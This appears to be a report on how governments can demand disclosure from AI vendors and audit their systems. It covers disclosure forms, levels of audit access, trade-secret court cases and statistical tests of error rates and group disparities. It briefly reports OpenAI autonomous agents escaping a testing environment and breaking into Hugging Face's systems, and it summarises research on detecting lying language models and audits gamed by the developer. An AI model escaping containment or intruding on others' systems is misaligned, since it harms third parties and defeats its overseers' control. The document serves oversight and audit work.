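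| Training data: source, selection, quality, period, filters and input features | Did the model learn from claims like the agency's? | Whether it learned from outdated benefit rules, or uses an input such as a postal code that stands in for race |
| Test data: source, quality, period and overlap with the training data | Does the accuracy figure apply to new claims? | Whether the model had already seen the claims in the test |
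| Earlier evaluations of the program that used the AI: method, data and results | Did the software reduce fraud where another agency used it? | Whether it caught more fraud or only started more investigations |
| Use of input data: how the system transforms and keeps it, and whether the vendor can see it | What happens to a claimant's medical file? | Whether the software drops part of the file before scoring, or the vendor keeps a copy |
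| Model: version, capabilities and safeguards | Is the version in use the one that somebody tested? | Whether old test results still apply |
| Intended purpose, likely side effects and known limitations | Did the vendor design the score for suspending payments? | Whether the vendor itself would have advised against doing so |
| Data protection measures | Are claimants' records safe in transit and in storage? | Whether an intruder could read the files or alter them |

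Overlap between test data and training data can inflate an accuracy figure, because a model may do well on cases it was trained on by having memorized them. Suppose half of the 10,000 claims in the vendor's test had also been in the training data, and the software got all of those right. Its 600 errors would all fall among the 5,000 new claims, so its accuracy on those would be 88 percent, compared with 94 percent on the whole test.

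Agencies had to consider each category but did not have to demand all of them. If an agency needed the information to meet a legal or policy requirement, though, it had to require it in the solicitation or contract. This rule probably covered most of the list, since an agency can hardly assess a system's impact without knowing its purpose, data and performance. The entry on the model was the weakest, because it applied only "to the extent it is available to the vendor". The vendor of the fraud software licensed its model from a secretive firm, so it could have answered that it didn't know.

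For large language models, M-26-04 now gives federal agencies a shorter list of things they must request: an acceptable use policy, user resources and "cards", which are short standard documents about a model, a system or its data. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that the cards include summaries of the training process, identified risks and scores on benchmarks, which are standard public tests. The memorandum also advises agencies not to force vendors to reveal model weights, according to ExecutiveGov. A Lawfare article objected that vendors have too much flexibility in what they provide and may evaluate themselves. Others can compare benchmark scores, but the scores don't show whether an assistant finds the decisive diagnosis in a 300-page medical file.

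### The GovAI FactSheet

Many state and local governments ask for similar information on a shared form. The form grew out of work in San José, California, where privacy staff asked companies about privacy and data use and found them hesitant to answer. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, staff elsewhere had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023. They became the GovAI Coalition, which published the form in March 2024 and had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025.

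The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* covers much of OMB's list. It asks what data the vendor used for training and testing, how well the system currently performs, what biases it has and under what conditions it performs poorly. It also asks whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the system's bias or accuracy, and whether the agency can see the study. But it doesn't ask whether the test and training data overlap, or what the vendor keeps of the data an agency enters.

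An earlier version, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, came with an example in which a fictitious company describes software that classifies sounds. The company names the data set, explains how it divided the data between training and testing, and admits that nobody has evaluated one possible bias. It also reports two scores for the same model, 0.968 and 0.357, on different scales that both end at 1. A vendor free to choose one score would presumably choose the first. The example still has a gap, because in the space for the methodology and results of any independent study, the company only offers to provide the results on request.

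### What vendors wrote

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed, each with answers to 23 open-ended questions. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. The products in the FactSheets included chatbots for residents, tools for reviewing permits and software that detects urban blight.

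Two researchers scored each answer separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. They used a three-level rubric that the Center for Democracy & Technology published in 2025 for judging AI transparency in the public sector. For testing, an answer gets a 1 if it contains no information or only reassurance. It gets a 2 if it contains something specific, such as a result without the method behind it. A 3 requires the method, the results, who did the testing, and when and how the vendor retests.

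Vendors did best at describing what their products are for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One of them wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Ten got a 2, including a vendor that had trained its permitting tool on project files from municipal departments but did not name the municipalities. The other seven got a 3.

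The answers on performance were worse. Of the 39 vendors, 21 gave no results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned some measure without giving a number. In a typical answer, one vendor wrote that its chatbot for office work "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests and from current customer feedback". Another vendor reported 79.5 percent precision for its chatbot, against a target of 90. This was unusually candid, but the vendor did not explain the test, so it got a 2, and no vendor got a 3.

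Some vendors answered the question about performance with business figures, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report. Buyers may well want these figures, but they don't measure accuracy. None of the vendors had tested on public data, which makes their results hard to compare. The lack of public testing is more excusable, since there may not be a public data set for some uses, such as permit review.

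The sample is small and comes from companies that had agreed to fill in the form. Vendors that avoid such forms may well disclose less. But a vendor might tell a customer privately what it won't put in a form that could become public, and the scores would not reflect that. Kuehnert and colleagues also had to decide which questions on the form matched which parts of the rubric, and other researchers might have matched them differently.

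*Opening the Book*, a much larger review by the Center for Democracy & Technology, found a similar pattern among companies that sell educational technology with AI. It used a related rubric to score the public information of more than 100 companies, which averaged 4 out of 16 points. Those that tried to be transparent mostly described the intended use of their products and made the information easy to find.

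### Why the answers are so thin

Kuehnert and colleagues attribute the thin answers mainly to the conditions under which vendors write them. Disclosure is voluntary, although a vendor must submit a form to join the coalition. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treat the form as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product.

Vendors also worry about competitors and the law. Anything they send to a government may become public under freedom-of-information laws, and one vendor warned that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not disclose its methods because they gave it an edge over other companies. Small firms without legal departments were especially worried.

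Many vendors also build on another company's model and can't find out what data it was trained on. Some told the researchers that they were willing to answer but couldn't.

These are good reasons for saying little about training data or methods, but much weaker reasons for leaving out test results. An integrator that knows nothing about a model's training can still test its own product, and an error rate doesn't reveal how the software works. A vendor that omits its error rate may not have measured it, or may fear that a rival will quote it to customers. The form doesn't show which, so an agency should ask the vendor whether a test exists.

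The coalition mostly reviews forms for completeness, so each government has to interpret the answers, often without anyone who has the technical knowledge. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) describes the same shortage of experts for the long technical checklists that Canada and Brazil use for purchasing, which require an AI expert to complete the assessments. Some buyers don't want technical answers. A finance specialist in a small city told Kuehnert and colleagues that they cared whether a product solved the problem, not how its makers had programmed it. A buyer can reasonably ignore the programming but would still need an error rate to know whether the product solved the problem.

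### Certifications as substitutes for evidence

According to Kuehnert and colleagues, agencies that can't judge vendors' answers often rely on SOC II reports and ISO standards as signs of a well-run company. A SOC II report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, mostly for keeping data secure and private. ISO standards come from an international standards body and typically cover how a company manages something, such as information security. The FactSheet encourages this reliance by having vendors list their certifications. Two of the examples it gives, HIPAA and FERPA, are actually federal privacy laws.

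Such certificates are useful evidence on data protection, the last row in the table above, but close to worthless on the other rows. The fraud software could keep every medical file secure and still flag 550 honest claimants. Kuehnert and colleagues found no comparable certification for how a model behaves or whether it suits a particular agency, which may explain why buyers give so much weight to the certificates that exist.

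Research on an older product can also mislead buyers. EdReports (2026), which reviews teaching materials, found that companies promoting AI in school products frequently cited studies of the established product that predated its AI features. A benefits agency could be misled this way if a vendor added a language model to its case management software but kept citing a study of the old version.

### The form as the start of a conversation

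Kuehnert and colleagues want governments to keep using the FactSheet. They argue that it works best as a starting point for discussion, because an agency can use a vague answer to decide what to ask next. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency could ask who reviews the outputs, how many they check and how often they change one. Another vendor wrote that the conditions for poor performance depend entirely on the use, so an agency could describe its own use and ask again.

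A privacy specialist in one city recalled a vendor that filled in the form imperfectly but honestly because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not expect a trap. TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by Ravit Dotan, one of the study's four authors, recommends that agencies judge a form by whether it can start a conversation, and that vendors stop treating it as a brochure. The study recommends adding independent audits, pilots and system tests to judge quality, and advises the coalition not to certify products based on the form alone.

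The advice is sensible, but the evidence that conversations improve disclosure is weaker than the evidence that forms don't. The evidence for conversations comes from interviews with people who were already active in the coalition, and the researchers did not follow purchases to see whether vendors later handed over test results. A good relationship also mainly helps the agency and the vendor. If the vendor explains its error rate in a meeting and nobody writes it down, an inspector general or a claimant's lawyer will never see it. The agency should have this conversation before it signs and put the answers in the contract.

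### Rewriting a vague accuracy claim

Suppose the vendor of the fraud software also wrote that its product "demonstrates high accuracy" in internal tests. An auditor can't test that, because it has no number, no data and no definition of an error. With the fictional figures used earlier, the vendor could have written this instead:

> In March 2026 our staff ran version 3.2 on 10,000 disability claims that a state agency closed in 2024. None of these claims was in the training data. We counted as fraudulent only the 200 claims in which an investigator had confirmed fraud. At a cutoff of 80, the software flagged 150 of the 200 fraudulent claims and 550 of the 9,800 others. We will repeat the test before releasing each new version. The agency and its auditors may see the score and outcome for every claim.

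An auditor could check nearly every sentence in the vendor's disclosure. They could run version 3.2 on the same claims to see whether it flags the same 700, and ask the developer to compare the claim numbers with its training data. They could also pull a sample of the 550 files to find out whether an investigator ever opened them. If not, some of those claims may be undetected fraud, and the vendor's count of honest people would be too high. The auditor could then repeat the test on the federal agency's own claims and ask for results by group.

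The new version reveals nothing about how the model works, so the vendor would have trouble calling it a trade secret. But it looks much worse than "high accuracy", and a vendor that volunteered it could lose the sale to a competitor that made a vaguer claim. An agency can prevent this by requiring every bidder to report the same counts in the same format.

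## Access to the system and claims of trade secrecy

To check a vendor's written answers, an auditor has to run the software, read its records or question the people who built it. Vendors allow some of these much more readily than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders who assess the most advanced AI models can often only send queries, and only if the developer allows it. An agency is in a stronger position because it can write access into the contract before it pays, but it has to know what access to ask for.

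### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual classification of auditors' access. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the system. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system, and an auditor can have it with or without the other kinds of access. The table applies these levels to the fictional fraud software.

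| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | How often the software flags honest claimants in a set of closed claims | Why it flags them, and whether this is the version in use | Open a test account and allow enough queries |
| Queries with raw scores and logs (grey-box) | Which data, version and settings lay behind one claimant's score of 86 | Why the model gives those data so much weight | Export the logs and settings, and explain them |
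| The model's internals (white-box) | How each input changes the score | Why the developer built it that way, and how caseworkers use it | Hand over the model, or let the auditor run tools on it securely |
| Design records, training data, past tests and staff interviews (outside-the-box) | What the model learned from, and which faults the developer already knew about | Whether the software behaves as the records describe | Find the records and make staff available |

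The term "grey-box" is ambiguous. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability a language model gives each possible next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for logs, prompts, configuration and records of the tools an AI agent called. The typical case it gives is a company that deploys someone else's model, and the benefits agency is in the same position. Because "grey-box access" in a contract could mean either, the agency should list the items it wants.

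White-box access is most useful when the model is fairly simple. With a conventional fraud model, an auditor could calculate how much each input contributed to the claimant's score of 86. A large language model has billions of weights, and the tools for interpreting them are still experimental. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tested such tools on a small language model and found that evidence from inside the model changed what audit reports cited. But a report can cite internal evidence that doesn't support its conclusion.

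Some auditors cannot query the system at all. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the French group La Quadrature du Net examined the family allowance fund's fraud detection algorithm in 2023 without being able to run it. The group built a copy from what it knew of the model and tested it on invented profiles of typical claimants. The paper's own simulations suggest that a copy can give reliable results if the auditor knows exactly what kind of model the original is and has plenty of real data, but auditors rarely have both.

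### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than queries. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and can't tell whether an answer came from the model or from a filter around it. With access to the model's weights, an auditor can search systematically for inputs that make the system fail.

Many of their examples concern deliberate attacks on language models and image classifiers. For a fraud score, outside information such as the developer's records probably matters more than the model's weights. If those records show that the training data came from unemployment claims, an auditor knows to test disability claims separately.

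*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it gives direct evidence about the particular system, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks for the vendor than deeper access. This is compatible with the argument that black-box access is insufficient, but neither argument shows how hard an agency should bargain for more.

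Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated three kinds of audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), varying the auditor's access, data and computing power. The first audit estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. They trained 1,650 small models with known gaps, then trained a second kind of model, which they call a probe, to estimate each gap from what an auditor could see. With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Seeing further inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3 points, which makes sense because the gap is a difference between outputs, and queries already show the auditor those.

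The second audit looked for cheating by a simulated developer, which sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power they had. Access to raw scores improved detection, as did access to the model's internal layers, but detection was far from perfect on average even with full access.

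The third audit tested detectors meant to identify when four large language models were lying. Detectors using 100 transcripts and access to one of the model's internal layers worked slightly better than those using 3,000 transcripts without that access. But the detectors were much less reliable on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, and for some of those lies, more access made them worse.

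The models in the first two audits had only five inputs and ran on artificial data, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a real fraud score, but the general result is still useful. To find out how often the software flags honest people, the agency should ask for more queries and assemble more closed claims before it disputes access to the weights. If it suspects the vendor of manipulating the test, queries alone are not enough. The auditor should also choose the test cases, because a company that picks the sample can make a system look fairer than it is. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) analyzes this tactic mathematically.

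### Why a test endpoint can mislead

Vendors often give auditors a test endpoint, a separate address that accepts test cases without affecting the live service. The endpoint may run a newer version of the model, lack a filter or treat blank fields differently. Any of these differences can make the results wrong for the deployed system, even if everyone is honest.

The same model can also behave differently depending on how a company runs it. Companies often store a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured the effect of this on models that classified public records. One language model selected 45 percent of the 20,000 people in an employment data set at full precision and 54 percent at reduced precision, a difference of roughly 1,800 people. The gap between men and women also fell from 5.7 to 4.2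 percentage points. As a result, the model passed an audit that allowed a gap of up to 5 points at reduced precision but failed it at full precision.

Zhang and Chu stress that their study did not show the reduced version to be fairer. When they made it select as many people as the full version, it failed too. Every result that changed between pass and fail in their study was close enough that chance could also have changed it. Smaller differences in arithmetic had very little effect. In one comparison, these differences changed about 40 of a smaller model's 204,204 decisions, though which people were affected depended partly on the hardware. An agency therefore need not worry much about the brand of chip, but it should insist that the test system run at the same precision as the live one.

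The benefits agency can check whether the endpoint runs the same software as the live system without seeing inside the model. Suppose the live system scored 500 claims last week and logged the inputs. The auditor sends the same inputs to the endpoint and compares the scores. If a claim that scored 86 now scores 79, the auditor is not testing the software that stopped the payment. This check also makes it harder for a vendor to cheat, because the agency already has the live scores. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so the auditor would have to repeat each query and compare the overall pattern of answers.

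### What help the vendor has to give

An auditor with a login and nothing else will waste a lot of time. The agency should get the vendor to promise the following before it signs:

- a test environment that matches the live service, including filters, data feeds and numerical precision
- a frozen version that the vendor won't change during the audit and will keep afterwards, so that others can repeat the tests
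- the configuration settings, such as the cutoff of 80 and the treatment of missing data
- an export of the logs in a searchable format
- an engineer who knows the system and can answer questions within a day or two
- enough time to investigate odd results and run the tests again

Being able to question an engineer who knows the system may be the most valuable form of access. If a log contains a field called "adj_7" that adds 20 points to some claims, an auditor without the engineer's help could spend a week guessing what it means. But the engineer works for the vendor, so the auditor should confirm important answers in the records or with a test.

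A frozen version matters because outsiders have trouble telling when a developer has changed a model. Brundage and colleagues list this and time limits among the obstacles assessors face. The GSA clause gives agencies the right to test a language model as deployed, but an agency that also wants a frozen version or an engineer's time would apparently have to negotiate for it.

A recent investigation at OpenAI shows how restrictive the terms of access can be even after a serious incident. OpenAI's autonomous agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public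 information from their report. Investigators can learn something under such terms, but they have little room to pursue unexpected findings, especially late in the visit.

### Vendors' objections

A trade secret is information that is valuable to a company because its competitors don't have it. Vendors fear that an auditor will leak one, or will later work for a rival. They also argue that someone who knew exactly how the fraud software worked could write false claims that score below 80. Sharing logs and training data may expose claimants' medical records. Spending two weeks with an auditor also takes an engineer away from improving the product, which hurts a small company more than a large one.

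All four objections are reasonable up to a point. Even queries carry some risk, because people have used them to copy models and extract training data. But the objections are more about how to conduct an audit than whether to conduct one. For instance, the agency can pay for the engineer's time, as the EU model clauses provide.

Companies have also argued that deep access is unnecessary. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The later experiments support Google's preference for output testing for measuring the size of a gap, but not when the company might be manipulating the answers.

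Vendors can also keep such secrets from their own customers, as Galdón-Clavell found in Barcelona. An agency denied this information can't explain its decisions, and two American courts have considered what should happen in such cases.

### Houston: teachers' scores that nobody could check

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly by scores from EVAAS, software that estimates a teacher's effect on students' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its code secret from the district and the teachers. The district made low scores a reason not to renew a contract and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

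The district admitted that it had never verified or audited the scores or hired anyone to do so. It also conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The union's expert failed as well, despite seeing much more of the code than a teacher could. Checking a score also required the data behind all the other scores, because each one depended on the results of other teachers' students. For the same reason, the district would not promptly correct a mistake. It told teachers that it would have to pay for the whole analysis again, and that everyone else's score might change.

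The district asked for summary judgment, which would have let it win without a trial. On May 4, 2017, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), refused this on one claim and granted it on the rest:

- Procedural due process, the right to a fair chance to contest the loss of a protected job: the court refused summary judgment, so the claim could go ahead.
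- Substantive due process, on the grounds that the scores were irrational and the system too vague: the district won.
- Equal protection: the district won.

The court did not make a final ruling that the district had violated the Constitution. It found that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. It relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests they could not check for themselves because the samples had already been destroyed.

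The court did not order SAS to reveal anything. It wrote that if a public agency makes high-stakes employment decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The agency then has to find a product it can explain or stop using the scores for such decisions. Houston had already dropped its contract with SAS in 2016.

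The ruling is narrow. The surviving claim was about whether teachers could check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly. The court treated whether the scores measured good teaching as a separate question and held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A claimant who lost disability payments because of a score of 86 could similarly argue for a way to check it. But this was one trial court's decision about teachers' jobs, and it does not bind other courts.

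### New Jersey: source code under a protective order

Corey Pickett faced a murder charge after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City. Some of the DNA traces were too small or too mixed for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to the company Cybergenetics. Its TrueAllele software identified Pickett as a source of DNA on a revolver and a ski mask.

The trial judge held a hearing on whether the method was reliable enough to use as evidence. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, testified for the prosecution. Before cross-examining him, the defense asked for the source code (the instructions that programmers write) and the records of its development, but the judge refused.

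On February 3, 2021, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It held that when prosecutors rely on an expert who uses novel DNA software of this kind, the defendant is entitled to the source code and related documents, including test records, bug reports and change logs. The defendant must first show a "particularized need", and a protective order must limit who sees the material and what they do with it. To assess the need, a judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property and any other relevant facts. The court found that Pickett had met this test, so it sent the case back to the trial court.

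The appeal judges did not rule that TrueAllele was unreliable or that its results were inadmissible, nor did they open the code to the public. They based their reasoning on the rights of people accused of crimes, so it does not automatically apply to benefits claimants. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reported that prosecutors later asked for reconsideration.

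Much of the dispute was about the terms of inspection, which matter just as much in an ordinary audit:

| Subject | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defense's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | By hand only, and the company keeps them | Notes, code excerpts and screenshots for the expert's report |
| Equipment | A separate computer for viewing the code; no phone or tablet | A separate computer, with any software the expert needs |
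| Supervision | A company representative and constant video recording | No such term |
| Breach | An automatic $1,000,000 fine and liability for all consequences | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Conflicts of interest | No commercial, research or employment interest in a competing product | No commercial or employment interest in a competing product |

The company later let the expert keep the notes but retained most of its other terms. Perlin argued against disclosure by estimating that reading all 170,000 lines of code, at ten lines an hour, would take about eight and a half years. That estimate is a better argument against limiting the expert to pen and paper. The defense's expert also objected that a rigorous inspection requires running the code, and that a ban on email would prevent consultation with biologists and statisticians.

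It is less clear how much source code review usually finds. The court pointed to FST, a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner used in thousands of cases and abandoned after outsiders examined its code. It also cited errors in a competing product, STRmix. STRmix (2021) publicly objected that some briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software. In a later case, *State v. Caneiro*, New Jersey prosecutors argued that a defense expert had exaggerated what code review had revealed about STRmix. They considered the many tests on samples with known answers more persuasive.

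The prosecutors' argument has some merit, since tests on known samples measure how often a program is wrong and reading code usually doesn't. But an error may affect only an unusual kind of sample that nobody tested. The tests also have to cover the version used in the case. Upturn, an advocacy group, told the court that the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited.

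### Ways to protect the vendor's secrets

A judge can punish anyone who leaks material covered by a protective order. But these orders are available only in court cases, and they may keep the findings as well as the code from the public. Outside court, an auditor has to rely on a nondisclosure agreement unless a statute gives them power to demand access. The agency should make sure that such an agreement protects the vendor's formula but allows the error rate to be disclosed.

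The vendor can also let auditors inspect the model on its own premises, so that no copy leaves the building. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. But the vendor then controls the room, the equipment and the schedule, as in New Jersey and at OpenAI. An auditor of a fraud score would also have to bring claimants' files into the building.

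A secure data room run by a neutral host solves that problem. The vendor supplies the model, the agency supplies the files, and the auditor takes away only results that the host has checked. British regulators have proposed something similar. However, someone has to pay for the room, and the copy of the model may differ from the live service. Some vendors of large language models would refuse to supply a copy.

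Auditors could instead work remotely through an interface that runs their tools on the model without letting them download it. Alternatively, they could develop their tests on a mock model and have the vendor run them on the real one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make such an interface flexible, thorough and secure at the same time. Someone with enough detailed output might be able to reconstruct the model's weights. If the vendor runs the tests, the auditor has to trust it to report the results honestly.

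Privacy-preserving methods protect the people whose records are in the data. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits using records of people on parole in Georgia and of low-income New Yorkers, and compared the results with those of audits that used complete data.

Differential privacy adds random noise to totals so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. This worked well for comparing groups unless the sample was small or the privacy setting very strict. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only totals of right and wrong decisions when it investigated the tax authority's childcare fraud algorithm, and its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination. But an auditor who has only totals can compare only the groups that were counted separately. Counts by gender, for example, wouldn't allow an auditor to check older women separately.

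Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones, and an auditor can analyze them freely. But all four programs that Zaccour and colleagues tried for generating them made disparities between groups look smaller than they were, and one always made the groups look equal. An agency should not accept synthetic data for measuring disparities.

Sharing less of the real data can also mislead. When the true gap between two groups was 7 percentage points, more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 people, and a quarter of samples of 500, showed the wrong group as disadvantaged. Leaving out an important input before running the model could hide a large disparity altogether. An auditor who doesn't know which inputs the model uses can't tell that one is missing, so the agency should get the complete list from the vendor even if the formula stays secret.

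## Testing accuracy and differences between groups

An auditor with access can run the software, but what they learn depends on which cases they run and how they count the errors. A vendor can report a correct figure that measures the wrong thing, as with the fictional fraud software's 94 percent accuracy.

### Designing the test

An evaluator starts by identifying the decision and the harm it can do. At the fictional benefits agency, the decision is to suspend payment, and the main harm is that an honest person loses their income. Missed fraud is also harmful, but the agency bears that loss. Overall accuracy counts wrongful suspensions and missed fraud equally, so the evaluator should measure them separately.

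The agency then draws a random sample of closed claims that the vendor has not seen. These should come from the same offices and involve the same disabilities as the claims the software will score. The sample should include difficult files, such as those with bad scans or missing fields, because the live system will have to score those too.

Establishing the true answers is usually the hardest part. Investigators look only at claims that somebody suspected, so everyone else appears honest in the records. If the software flags a fraud that nobody ever noticed, the flag counts as an error in the test. If investigators used to concentrate on one neighborhood, the records show more fraud there, and the software scores better for targeting the same neighborhood again.

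The best remedy is to have investigators examine a random sample of claims without seeing the scores, but this is expensive. In the vendor's fictional test, the software left 9,300 claims unflagged, and 50 of those were fraudulent. Investigators who examined a random 500 of the unflagged claims would find only about three frauds.

The evaluator must also use the agency's cutoff, which is 80. A lower cutoff catches more fraud but also flags more honest people, so a result at 90 is a poor guide to a system that suspends payments at 80. If the agency uses the test results to choose its cutoff, it needs to measure the errors on new claims, because the cutoff will have been picked to suit the first set.

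Finally, the evaluator reports the errors for each group of claimants. If the agency does not record ethnicity or other relevant characteristics, someone has to collect them or find a substitute. It is best to choose the groups before seeing any results, because someone who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level will find one "significant" difference on average, even if no real differences exist.

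### Error rates and the disparate impact ratio

With the figures from the vendor's test, the two error rates are:

- **False positive rate** = honest claims flagged ÷ all honest claims = 550 ÷ 9,800 = 5.6%
- **False negative rate** = fraudulent claims missed ÷ all fraudulent claims = 50 ÷ 200 = 25%

An auditor should report both the false positive rate and the share of flagged claimants who were honest. The 550 honest claimants who were flagged make up 5.6 percent of all honest claimants, but nearly four in five of everyone flagged. The first figure, which sounds much better, is an honest claimant's risk of a suspension. A caseworker needs the second figure to judge how far to trust a flag.

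An overall rate can also hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,800 honest claimants have a mental illness as their main disability, and the software flags 240 of them, or 12 percent. It flags 310 of the other 7,800, or 4 percent. Honest claimants with a mental illness are three times as likely as the others to lose their payments, although the overall rate is 5.6 percent.

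A third measure compares how often a process selects people from different groups:

- **Disparate impact ratio** = one group's selection rate ÷ the reference group's selection rate

Galdón-Clavell used the group with the best outcome as the reference group. An auditor can calculate the ratio from the decisions alone, without knowing the correct answers, so it doesn't measure whether the decisions were right.

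The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Among the honest claimants above, 88 percent of those with a mental illness keep their payments, compared with 96 percent of the others, so the ratio is 0.92 and the gap seems small. If the auditor counts suspensions instead, the rates are 12 percent and 4 percent, and the ratio is 3. When the harmful outcome is rare, the ratio of good outcomes will nearly always be close to 1, so the auditor should report the ratio of harmful outcomes too.

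### How many cases are enough

Suppose a hiring tool selects 30 percent of the applicants in one group and 40 percent in another. The ratio is 0.75, which is below the common benchmark of 0.80. How much this means depends on the number of applicants. An approximate 95 percent interval for the ratio, with n people in each group, is:

0.75 × e^(±1.96 × s), where s = √(0.70 ÷ (0.30 × n) + 0.60 ÷ (0.40 × n))

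With 100 people per group, s is about 0.196, so the auditor divides and multiplies 0.75 by about 1.47. Larger groups narrow the interval:

| People per group | Approximate 95% interval | What an auditor can say |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 to 1.10 | The data fit a serious disparity, but also fit none at all |
| 1,000 | 0.66 to 0.85 | The tool selects the first group less often, but the ratio may be on either side of 0.80 |
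| 10,000 | 0.72 to 0.78 | The ratio is below 0.80 |

An auditor with 100 people per group should report that the test was too small to show whether the tool passed or failed. The confidence interval also accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If the vendor picked the applicants, a larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting any bias in that selection.

The 0.80 benchmark comes from the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection. Galdón-Clavell treats it as a benchmark and not a legal determination, and points out that neither EU nor Spanish law has an equivalent number. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap than the benchmark allows could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if it involved very few people. An employer could also defend a selection method by showing that the job required it,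 which can't be determined from a ratio. Results near 0.80, such as the 0.786 for women in one part of the Barcelona audit, need particular care.

A system can make no errors in a test and still have an error rate above zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n correct results in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3 ÷ p, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 comparisons with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error. The comparisons must also be independent, so ten photos of one person provide less evidence than one photo each of ten people.

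### NIST's tests of face recognition

Outside testing is more developed for face recognition than for almost any other AI that governments buy. The main tester is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory. Every four months, each company can submit one algorithm to each of the main tracks of NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. NIST runs the algorithms itself, so companies can't choose the photos or how to count errors.

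The evaluation covers two tasks. In one-to-one matching, the software checks whether two photos show the same person, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many searching, it compares a photo with everyone in a database, as when police try to identify a suspect. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* defines the errors in a search as follows:

- **False positive rate:** the share of searches for people who are *not* in the database that return someone anyway
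- **False negative rate:** the share of searches for people who *are* in the database that fail to return them

In facial recognition, accuracy and differences between groups both depend on a threshold. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns only pairs that score at or above the threshold. The score is not a probability, and companies use different scales, so a score of 0.8 from one product can't be compared with 0.8 from another. The meaning of a score may also change between versions of the same product.

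Police often set no threshold, or a low one, and have someone look through the candidates. NIST therefore publishes separate results without a threshold. Those results cover only searches for people who are in the database. Without a threshold, the software always returns the closest matches, so if the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is the wrong person.

To compare groups in one-to-many searches, NIST uses a database of about 728,000 border-crossing photos of 350,000 people. It searches the database with about 858,000 higher-quality photos from immigration applications. It has no data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth as a substitute and chooses countries with little recent migration from other continents. The eight groups are men and women from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe.

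For one algorithm, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women. For another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. Part of such a gap comes from the database, because larger groups offer more chances of a false match. But this database holds only about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, so group size can't explain most of a 200-fold gap. NIST warns that the figures do not carry over to other databases. The figures are still useful for comparing algorithms, and an agency could reasonably prefer the second one.

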